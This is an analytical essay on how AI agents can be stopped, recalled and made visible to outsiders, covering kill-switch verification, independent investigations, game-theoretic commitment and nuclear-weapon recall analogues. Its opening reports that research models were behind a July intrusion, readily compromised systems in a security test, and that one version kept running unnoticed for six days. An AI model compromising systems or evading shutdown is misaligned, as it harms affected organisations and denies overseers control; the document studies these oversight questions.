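A statement about an agent under one set of permissions may not apply under another. HubSpot's business agents require approval for actions by default, but Staufer and colleagues note that agents started by automatic triggers can work without it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness and instructions. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily models compromised computer systems during a security test. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model had ChatGPT's harness and instructions. A favourable report on the model in ChatGPT would therefore have been poor evidence about the same model in OpenAI's research environment.

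Claims that an agent has been stopped are especially hard to check from outside. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work with the family of research models behind the intrusion had shut down. It then found another version of the model, with little traffic, and shut that down on July 29. If the company could miss a running version for six days, an outsider had little chance of noticing it. Similarly, OpenAI's description of Control Room explains how the system should stop a job, but outsiders can't use the description to observe whether it does.

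Similarly, a rival can't verify that a company has paused its AI research just by seeing no new products, because a company that is still working may also release none for months. A cryptographic signature on the company's statement doesn't prove that the statement is true, only who made it and that nobody has altered it.

Outsiders can check more if a company lets them in. After the July incident, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their findings are more credible than an unsupported statement from the company, but OpenAI had agreed to the visit and could remove material from the report.

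A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms of access extremely restrictive, and wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. METR employs two of the investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

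Permanent access could let outsiders check for problems before anything goes wrong. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Perez would go further and give authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. An evaluator who could see every running job might be able to confirm a pause, but the company would have to show that the list of jobs was complete.

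### How much outsiders should see

Making every agent fully visible would also cause problems, including risks to users' privacy. If an agent carried the same public identifier everywhere, anyone who combined records from a clinic, a pharmacy and an insurer might work out what illness its user has.

Visibility can also reveal trade secrets. Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to pay up to $50 an item, and a supplier would accept $40. If the supplier can see the limit, it can ask for $50, which would cost the shop an extra $2,000 on an order of 200 items.

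Attackers could use the same information to choose their targets. A public list of permissions would show which agents can move money, and details of a company's monitoring might help an intruder avoid it.

The main reply is that a company can disclose different facts to different people. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user. A website might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while authorised parties could obtain the user's name for legal action. For the payment agent, the bank could see the agent's spending limit, and suppliers could get a verified company name and a number to call if something went wrong.

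For internal systems, Stix and colleagues propose a similar arrangement they call targeted transparency. Companies would share information about a system's abilities, test results and safeguards with selected employees and government agencies. Rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides already include similar disclosure. Governments could offer companies access to energy or better security in return.

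Targeted disclosure convincingly answers the objection that visibility would expose everything to everyone, but it has weaknesses. An intermediary that held the identities of millions of users would attract thieves. Information also has to reach the right person quickly. Hugging Face needed to know within hours whose agents were in its systems, so a confidential quarterly summary would not have helped. And companies have the most reason to withhold information from rivals, so a rival may have to decide how to respond to an announced pause without seeing any of the evidence for it.

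## How recall and visibility change threats and promises

Being able to call an agent back gives a company an extra option, but that option can be a disadvantage in a dispute with a rival. Schelling (1980) explains why in *The Strategy of Conflict* with the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. So he first makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

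The bet works only if the buyer can't cancel it and the seller knows about it. If the buyer can cancel it, the seller can hold out for more. If the seller doesn't know about it, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Schelling points out that even if the bet is enforceable, the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet is much stronger if the third person is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

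An agent with fixed instructions can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling describes a messenger who carries an offer so far from the sender that no new orders can arrive before the deadline. A modern version is the bidding agent whose owner locks its program until the auction closes. In both cases, a rival who discovered that the agent could be called back would have less reason to give in.

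### A game of chicken on a one-lane bridge

Two delivery companies have trucks at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each truck can wait (yield) or drive on (stand). If both wait, they lose a little time agreeing who goes first. If both drive on, they get stuck in the middle. The table lists the value of each outcome, first to one company (the owner) and then to its rival.

| | Rival yields | Rival stands |
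|---|---|---|
| Owner yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Owner stands | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Games with this structure are called chicken. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which one truck stands and the other yields, and a mixed equilibrium in which each company stands half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, yielding is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and standing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so neither company has a reason to change.

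Now the owner hands its truck to an agent and orders the agent to stand firm. The result depends on what the rival can see and whether the owner can recall the agent.

| The owner's agent | What the rival does | Owner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and irrevocable | Yields, because 1 is better than 0 | 3 |
| Secret and irrevocable | Stands half the time, as before | 1.5 |
| Visible, with free recall after the rival moves | Stands, expecting the owner to back down | 1 |
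| Visible and irrevocable, but the rival has sent one too | Stands | 0 |

The secret agent earns no more than the owner would have without it, because it can't change the rival's behaviour, and both choices are worth 1.5 against a rival who stands half the time.

The recallable agent does worse. Once the rival's truck is on the bridge, the owner gets 0 by letting the agent continue and 1 by calling it back. The rival can work this out in advance, so it drives on. If recalling the agent reduces the owner's payoff by *c*, backing down is worth 1 − *c*, and the threat fails unless *c* is at least 1. At exactly 1, the owner gets 0 either way. A smaller reduction doesn't stop the rival and leaves the owner worse off than if recall were free. If *c* is 0.6, for example, the owner still backs down but gets 0.4 instead of 1.

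The loss might be a contractual penalty or a damaged reputation. Schelling's example is a union whose leaders stir up the members before a wage negotiation. If the leaders would lose their positions by accepting less than $2 an hour, the employer can see that they cannot compromise.

The rival may also suspect that there is a recall button it can't see. If it thinks there is a probability *r* that the owner will back down, driving on is worth 3*r* and waiting is worth 1, so it will wait only if *r* is below one third. An owner who has removed the button but can't prove it can still fail to deter the rival.

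### Mistakes and simultaneous commitments

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a strategy, including a randomized one, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. The result assumes one leader and that the other side chooses its best reply.

On the bridge, the rival might fail to yield because its driver misreads the situation or its brakes fail. If this happens with probability *e*, a visible, irrevocable agent earns 3(1 − *e*) on average. This exceeds the 2 from mutual yielding only if *e* is below one third, and the 1.5 from the mixed equilibrium only if *e* is below one half.

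The chance of a mistake gives the owner a reason to keep a secret recall button. With *e* at 0.2, a truly irrevocable agent earns 2.4. An agent that the rival wrongly believes to be irrevocable earns 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6, because the owner can call it back when the rival fails to yield. Rivals know owners have this incentive, so an honest claim of irrevocability is harder to believe.

Another danger is that both sides commit to incompatible positions. Schelling imagines negotiators who bargain by post, each bound by his final offer as soon as he signs it. If their letters cross, both are bound before either can read the other's offer. Schelling adds that a negotiator known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side can't hope to discourage him by committing first. An agent that accepts no incoming messages would have the same advantage, but two such agents would be especially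 likely to make incompatible commitments.

Suppose the two companies in the bridge example decide at the same moment whether to send a visible, irrevocable agent, and a company that doesn't send one can still react to what it sees. If neither sends one, they play the ordinary game and expect 1.5 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company sends an irrevocable agent 60% of the time. Sending one is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and not sending one is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The trucks get stuck in 40% of encounters, compared with 25% in the ordinary game. Both companies would be better off if irrevocable agents didn't exist, although each would like to be the only one that has them.

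Uncertain recall costs can also produce a jam. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled two bargainers who each make a demand and only then learn their own cost of backing down, but not the other's. If their demands are incompatible, they decide at the same time whether to back down, and sometimes neither does. Suppose both trucks' agents have set off and each owner has an independent 70% chance of finding recall too costly. Both trucks will keep going in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of these encounters, even if owners always back down when recall is not too costly.

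### When the rival can't see clearly

The cases so far assume that the rival sees the commitment either perfectly or not at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of a wrong observation can eliminate the advantage of moving first. This is surprising because an observation that is right 99% of the time seems almost as good as a perfect one.

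*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment with a game that makes the reasoning easier to follow. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower sees a signal of that choice before also choosing S or C. The table shows their earnings in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
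| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

With a perfect signal, the follower does best by copying the leader, so the leader chooses S and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a follower who is certain that the leader chose S will treat a signal of C as an error and still choose S. The leader can then earn 6.40 by switching to C, so both choosing S is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the one in which both choose C.

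The bridge case is different because standing is already the owner's best reply to a rival who always yields. The outcome in which the owner stands and the rival yields therefore remains possible despite noise, but the owner can no longer guarantee it. A rival convinced that the owner's agent will yield can dismiss a contrary signal as an error and drive on, and the owner's best reply is then to yield. Bagwell's result can remove an advantage or only make it uncertain, depending on the game.

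In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If players can choose randomly, his game has another equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome. With 1% noise in Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A follower who sees the signal C can't tell whether the leader chose C or the signal is wrong, and chooses S about 49% of the time. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

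Huck and Müller tested which prediction better matched what people do. They assigned 40 economics students to each of three conditions, in which the signal was always right, wrong 1% of the time, or wrong 10% of the time. Nobody met the same partner twice. Another 22 people later played a longer version with 10% noise.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | Both chose S | Both chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
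| None | 5 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 5 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 24% |

A 1% error rate did not remove the leader's advantage. With a 10% error rate, leaders were cautious at first, but more of them chose S as they gained experience. Followers mostly acted as if the signal was correct. Of the 212 times they saw the signal S in the noisy games, they chose C only 16 times, and leaders learned to rely on this. The experiment suggests that people can deter a rival through an imperfect signal, although the sums were small and everyone knew the exact error rate, which a company assessing a rival's agent rarely would.

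The cost of observing a commitment can matter as much as the quality of the signal. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader, fully rational players reach the same outcome as if the leader's action were hidden. The follower has no reason to pay to see a choice it can predict, so the leader expects not to be observed and has no reason to stick to that choice. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if people are less than perfectly rational, which fits Huck and Müller's results. An owner who wants its commitment to have an effect should therefore make it easy to check.

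### Agents with hidden instructions

A rival often knows that it faces an agent but not what the agent's instructions are. This difference matters in economic research on delegation, where the agents are people such as managers and lawyers. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when everyone can see the delegates' contracts, the players who hire them can reach any outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

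Hidden contracts are much weaker commitments. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) argues that they leave a game's equilibrium outcomes unchanged if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing a delegate, and the delegate must share the employer's preferences about income and effort. Without these conditions, a hidden contract can work as a commitment. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) likewise finds that a hidden contract can help, depending on how the employer directs the delegate, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to find out.

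*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) considers a rival who can see the delegate but not the contract. In its example, a proposer makes one of two offers to a responder. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will accept the low offer because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes it.

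The responder could instead hire a delegate who gets paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the proposer can read that contract, the only sensible choice is to make the high offer. Hiring the delegate is then worthwhile if the total cost is below $4. If the contract is hidden, the proposer has to guess why the responder hired anyone. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a sensible proposer would suspect a tough contract, because paying someone to accept the low offer would waste money. The argument assumes the responder can't secretly change the contract after the game begins.

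This reasoning is less convincing for AI agents. A company may use one to save labour, so others can infer little from its presence about how it will bargain. Its owner can also usually change its instructions at any time without telling anyone, which violates the assumption about the contract.

People don't always expect a delegate to be tough, even a human one. In an experiment with a similar game, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001, *Strategic Delegation*) found that responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate with hidden instructions, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a harsh offer. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share. An owner who sends an agent with secret orders to be firm may therefore get worse offers than by negotiating in person.

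### Promises

A threat commits the owner to do something that would hurt both sides if the rival refused to give way. A promise commits the owner to do something that benefits the rival when the owner would prefer not to. Owners rarely have to carry out threats that work, but they have to keep promises that work. An owner is therefore tempted to recall an agent assigned to carry out a threat when the rival refuses, and one assigned to keep a promise after the rival has done its part.

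Suppose a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, who offers $80 for it. The buyer's agent has instructions to pay on delivery. If the buyer can secretly recall the agent after the part arrives, the supplier might get nothing. The supplier should make the part only if it thinks the chance of payment is at least 60/80 = 75%. If the buyer can't persuade the supplier that the chance is that high, the buyer loses the $20 it would have gained from the deal, even if it intended to pay.

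A recall window that protects an owner from errors can also weaken the owner's promises. The bank in the payment example lets the company withdraw a payment within 60 seconds, so a careful supplier would wait that long before shipping. A longer window would let the company catch more misdirected payments, but it would also make every supplier wait longer.

On the bridge, the owner could combine the two kinds of commitment by telling its agent to yield if the rival yields and stand if the rival stands. If the rival moves first and believes this, it gets 2 by yielding and 0 by standing, so it yields. But the owner could gain by interfering in either case, getting 3 instead of 2 by standing after the rival yields, or 1 instead of 0 by yielding after the rival stands. A rival who expects this interference gets 1 by yielding and 3 by standing, so it stands and the owner gets 1.

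Software may be able to make some promises that people can't. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies promises to forget (the "recall" in the title means memory). A possible buyer can't judge the value of an inventor's secret design without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. A person can't reliably forget the design, but an agent could inspect it, report whether it is worth the price, and delete it if there is no sale. The promise is worthless if the buyer has kept a hidden copy, which would have the same effect as a secret recall button.

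Promises can also serve harmful purposes. In a ransomware attack, a criminal encrypts a company's files and demands money to restore them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this extortion becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee that the files will be restored after payment. A victim who would lose $10,000 without the files will pay $4,000 only if the chance of getting them back is above 40%. An AI agent that was certain to restore the files after payment would remove that doubt.

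### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to make conditional commitments. Each player hands its decision to a computer program, which reads the other player's program before choosing. If neither player can gain by submitting a different program, the outcome is called a program equilibrium.

For the bridge, each company could submit a program that yields if the other program is an exact copy of itself and stands otherwise. If both companies do this, both programs yield and each company gets 2. If one company switches to a different program, the other company's program stands, so the company that switched gets 1 if its program yields and 0 if it stands. Neither company can therefore gain by switching. Two agents with unconditional orders to stand would have earned 0 each.

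The rule fails if one company's program has even an extra space in it, because the two programs are then no longer identical and the trucks get stuck. It also does badly against a rival who is already committed to standing, because the truck following the rule stands too and gets 0 when yielding would have earned 1.

Two conditional rules can also be impossible to satisfy together. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper's solution is to make each commitment respond to the other side's commitment instead of to its final action. A shop's rule would have to set a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

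Kalai and colleagues prove that when two players know each other's payoffs and can make commitments of this kind, they can reach any average result possible in the original game in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. On the bridge, either company can guarantee itself 1 by yielding, so mutual yielding, worth 2 each, is an equilibrium. But so is a result of 1 each, which is worse than the 1.5 they would expect without any commitments. The programs make good outcomes possible, but the companies would still have to settle on one.

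Reading a modern agent is also much harder than reading a few lines of code. A model has billions of parameters, and a rival who inspected them couldn't easily predict what the model would do on the bridge. The rule would be easier to check if it were in the harness, where a short piece of ordinary code could block any action that breaks it. The rival would then only need to inspect that code and confirm that the agent has no other way to act.

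Readable code is convincing only if it is the code that runs. Schlegel and Sun note that such commitments can fail if someone can change a program after the inspection. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. At the time, these proofs worked for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower.

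A method that takes less computation is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that lets outsiders check which code it is running. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which this slowed computation by no more than 7%. The guarantee is imperfect because researchers have found ways to extract information from such chips. It also covers only half of what Schelling requires, since the check can show a rival which instructions the agent has, but the owner may still be able to switch off the machine.

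### When others can see that an agent is cautious

If visibility helps a stubborn agent, it should harm one that gives way. On the bridge, a rival who sees that the owner's agent always yields will stand, leaving the owner with a payoff of 1. If the agent's caution were secret and the rival stood half the time, the owner would get 1.5 on average.

Owners therefore have a reason to publicise stubborn agents and keep quiet about cautious ones. Keeping quiet stops working if rivals notice the pattern, because they can then take silence as a sign of caution. A law requiring all owners to disclose their agents' instructions would help the owners of stubborn agents most.

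Automated cars are a natural test of this, because their makers have to design them to avoid collisions. A car that always brakes for obstacles is an agent that anyone can recall by standing in its way. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball applied the game of chicken to pedestrian crossings and predicted that people would step out in front of such cars with impunity. This would slow the cars on busy streets and might put off some buyers. The prediction comes from a model, and it depends on pedestrians recognising the cars and trusting them to stop.

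A lamp that shows when a car is driving itself would make automated cars easy to recognize. Suppose one car in five is automated and always yields, while the other cars stand 70% of the time. A driver who can't tell them apart should expect a car to stand 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. With the payoffs from the bridge, yielding is worth 2 − 0.56 = 1.44 and standing is worth 3 × 0.44 = 1.32, so she yields to everyone. If a lamp marks the automated cars, she can push in front of them and yield only to the others. Her payoff against an automated car rises from 2 to 3, and its passengers' payoff falls from 2 to 1.

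The bridge payoffs understate the danger on a real road, where a collision is much worse than getting stuck. If a crash were worth −100 to the driver, she would push in only if she thought the chance of the car failing to brake was below about 1%. Drivers may not be that sure the car will brake, particularly when the technology is new. An automated car can also record the number plate of anyone who cuts in, so a driver who pushes in may be penalised later, which the simple game leaves out.

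Visible plans can attract exploitation even when an agent isn't especially cautious. Sun and colleagues describe this problem in cryptocurrency trading, where people submit small programs that place orders for them. The intermediary who sequences the orders can read a program before it takes effect. If the program will buy a token at any price up to $105, and the current price is $100, the intermediary can buy first and resell to it at close to $105. The trader has made a visible commitment that is hard to withdraw, and the intermediary profits from it.

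### AI agents as commitment devices

Hammond and colleagues expect people to use AI agents to make commitments because agents can follow more complicated conditions than most contracts contain. They see benefits in this, such as agents that can be trusted to erase private information. But a threat may be credible only to the extent that no person can intervene, so companies and governments could have a reason to remove human control when mistakes would do the most harm. Their best-known example is the Soviet Union's automated system for nuclear retaliation.

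If several parties do this, each may hurry to commit before the others, as on the bridge. Agents could also react to one another's commitments, so a few threats could set off many more. Hammond and colleagues support these concerns mainly with theory and historical cases, not measurements of deployed AI agents. They also note that letting agents read each other's programs has no practical applications yet.

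Keeping a person in charge doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. A system that can be recalled in principle can still act as if it couldn't be. This is the worst combination for the people it might harm, because a rival who knows about the override may not be deterred, and the operators may fail to use it.

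Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the areas in which agents may make commitments and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also suggest relying more on reputation, which identifiers for agents would make easier to track. A company whose agents have kept their promises a thousand times has a lot to lose by recalling an agent to avoid a payment, so its promises can be credible even if it keeps the ability to stop its agents. Reputation can also support threats, but to acquire it the owner has to carry out some threats that hurt its own interests.

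An owner might also keep the ability to stop its agent in an emergency while giving up recall as a bargaining tool. The owner could give the only stop key to an outside company that may use it for faults, such as a broken sensor, but not because a rival has refused to yield. Like the third person in Schelling's bet, the company would need a reputation for never making exceptions. If the rival thought there was more than a one-third chance that the company would step in to prevent a jam, it would still drive onto the bridge.

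Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when the commitment fails. If the agent is bidding on a painting, the key holder would let the owner overpay, a risk the owner can accept for itself. If the agent is driving a truck, the key holder would have to do nothing while two vehicles approached each other, which endangers people who never agreed to the arrangement.

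## Recallable and irrecallable forces in a crisis

Long before AI agents existed, governments had to decide which of their forces they could call back. In a nuclear confrontation, a government wants its rival to believe it will fight, but it does not want to start a war over a false alarm. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, depends largely on whether each side's weapons could survive an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Schelling's version of this condition, in which neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

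Suppose a country values peace at 0, being struck first at −100 and striking first at −60. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100*p*, so it gains by striking first once *p* exceeds 60%. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's weapons, striking first might be worth −20, and the threshold falls to 20%. If the rival's weapons are safe in submarines, it might be worth −95, and the threshold rises to 95%. A false alarm that raised *p* to 50% would lead to war only if the rival's weapons were easy to destroy.

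### Bombers and missiles

A bomber takes hours to reach a distant target, and its crew can turn back at any time before releasing a weapon. A government that receives a doubtful warning can therefore send its bombers up, where an attack on their bases can't destroy them, and decide later whether to use them. From the late 1950s, American bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so they would not attack if communications failed.

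Rivals can also see bombers take off, so a government can use them as a signal. The signal is weak if the government loses nothing by turning them back. In October 1969 President Nixon sent nuclear-armed bombers on patrol towards the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make concessions. The bombers went home after a few days, and no concessions followed. Patrols are also risky. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

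A ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. If a country fears losing its missiles on the ground, it has to launch them before the attacking missiles arrive. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reports that American personnel have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine. The group argues that keeping hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes makes a mistaken launch more likely.

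| Force | Point of no return | What a rival can see | Danger in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber with a crew | Release of the weapon | Take-off and patrol | The rival mistakes a precaution for an attack |
| Ballistic missile | Launch | The heat of the launch | Leaders have minutes to judge a warning |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Release of the weapon, or loss of the radio link | The aircraft but not its instructions | The owner loses control of it |
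| Long-range nuclear torpedo | Launch, if it accepts no later orders | Very little | It arrives after the war has ended |

Uncrewed aircraft could extend the advantages of bombers. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. But recalling an uncrewed aircraft depends entirely on software and a radio link. An owner who cut the link to keep hackers out would also be unable to recall the aircraft.

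The torpedo in the table is Russia's Poseidon, also known as Status-6. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire during that time but the torpedo couldn't receive orders, it would still arrive.

### Destroying a missile in flight

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed a way to stop a missile after launch. He pointed out that safety officers could already destroy a test missile that went off course, but nobody could do the same to a nuclear-armed one. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would make every effort to destroy the weapon or render it harmless. Frankel found no sign that the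 US government had studied how to do this.

In his design, satellites or radar detect the launch and report it to a control centre. If nobody with authority ordered the launch, the centre sends a coded destruct signal by satellite, and the missile destroys itself in space. A transmitter of about 12 watts would be powerful enough. The centre immediately tells the target country where to look.

Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country couldn't tell that it was harmless and might retaliate. A conventional explosion might not convince the target either, since someone could fake one without damaging the warhead. Frankel therefore considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, whose X-rays the target's satellites could detect. Proving that the warhead has been disabled matters as much as disabling it, because the target may have only minutes to decide whether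 to respond.

The main objection is that an enemy might obtain the codes and destroy missiles that a government had launched deliberately. An enemy who controlled the destruct system could disarm a country, much as an intruder who controlled a company's kill switch could halt all its agents. Frankel replied with several safeguards:

- Each code is a random number, so intercepting one reveals nothing about the others.
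- The missile accepts only a few attempts. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so 100 guesses would succeed about once in 43 million times.
- Different centres hold different codes, or different parts of the same code, so a spy in one place could affect only a small part of the force.
- After an irreversible decision to attack, the government can send a disable code that permanently switches off the missile's destruct system.

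The disable code is Frankel's strongest answer to the threat of a stolen destruct code, which is useless once the destruct system is off. But after the disable code is sent, the missiles can no longer be recalled. Frankel would therefore not send it to missiles launched on a warning that leaders were still checking, so a thief could still destroy those missiles. A country under attack might also lose the transmitters it needed to send the disable code. The answer is convincing for a planned attack but weaker for retaliation, when a government would most need its missiles to work.

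Frankel also noted that a destruct system could make a country's threat to launch on warning more believable, because leaders would have about 20 more minutes to check the warning while their missiles were in flight. On the one-lane bridge, free recall ruined the threat because the rival expected the owner to back down. Here the rival doubts the threat because leaders might fear acting on a false warning, and recall reduces that fear. Being able to destroy missiles in flight might also tempt a leader to launch them as a bluff. Frankel thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unlikely, but no leader in those years had been able to destroy a missile in flight.

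According to an article in War on the Rocks, US safeguards still focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president orders a launch, for example with locks that require a code to arm a warhead.

### A hidden automatic threat

The Soviet Union took a different approach to the shortage of time. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers disagree about how automatic it was, and some say it never entered service. The usual account, which Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct from interviews, has the following steps:

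1. Leaders switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still reach the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to officers in a bunker.
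5. If those officers decide to launch, rockets fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system could not deter an attack. Former officers said that its purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. Perimeter let a leader wait to see whether a warning was real without giving up the chance to retaliate. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. A leader who received the same report would have had much less reason to act on it if Perimeter was switched on.

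Because Perimeter was secret, it could not deter the United States, and American planners could not take it into account. They might have attacked Soviet command posts believing that this would prevent retaliation. Perimeter also moved some of the risk of error from the leaders to the sensors, although it had safeguards. It required both an explosion and a loss of contact, and it left the final decision to humans.

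Revealing such a system might not have been enough either. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation is software, so its owner may be unable to show a rival that it exists and is switched on.

### Weapons that have to stop themselves

International law has dealt with weapons beyond their owners' control for more than a century. A naval mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship and whether or not the war is over. The Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines therefore required certain weapons to become harmless by themselves:

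- An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it.
- An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose.
- A torpedo had to become harmless after missing its target.

Countries also had to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stopped watching over the mines, they had to notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. The convention combined a built-in stop with an early form of observability. The exception for military needs weakened the duty to give notice, because the country at war could judge for itself when notice was safe.

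The US Defense Department applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Under its Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, developers must test that such a weapon completes an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time limits.

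If communications fail, a weapon can't ask its operator whether to continue, so it can comply only by ending the attack. But this depends on the weapon detecting that it has gone outside its limits. If it misidentifies a civilian aircraft as a missile, it may detect no error and continue. The directive is also a rule for the US military's own weapons and has no equivalent of the Hague notice to other countries.

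### Surveys on automated threats

Researchers have few, if any, nuclear crises with automated weapons to study, so they ask people how they would respond. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and 117 members of Parliament. All respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

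Respondents then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one form of the threat, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. Members of the public read one form, while the MPs read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| Response to automation | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
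|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

The first public sample read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The other two groups read a milder version without that sentence, which may explain part of the difference. Making the threat explicit had the clearest effect. In the first sample, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after reading the vague warning, compared with 56% after reading an explicit threat.

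Puzzlingly, automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have found it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

Surveys with random assignment are good at isolating the effect of a few words on people's opinions, but respondents face no pressure and no opponent responds to their choices. A real government would also have to persuade its rival that an automated threat was real, which is the main practical difficulty with such threats. This survey removed that difficulty, because both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that an automated threat can influence people once it has been proven, but little evidence about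 threats without such proof.

### Wargames with drones and thinking machines

In a wargame, people take the roles of governments or commanders and respond to one another's moves. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran one for a 2020 report on how autonomous systems affect deterrence. An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the game move by move.

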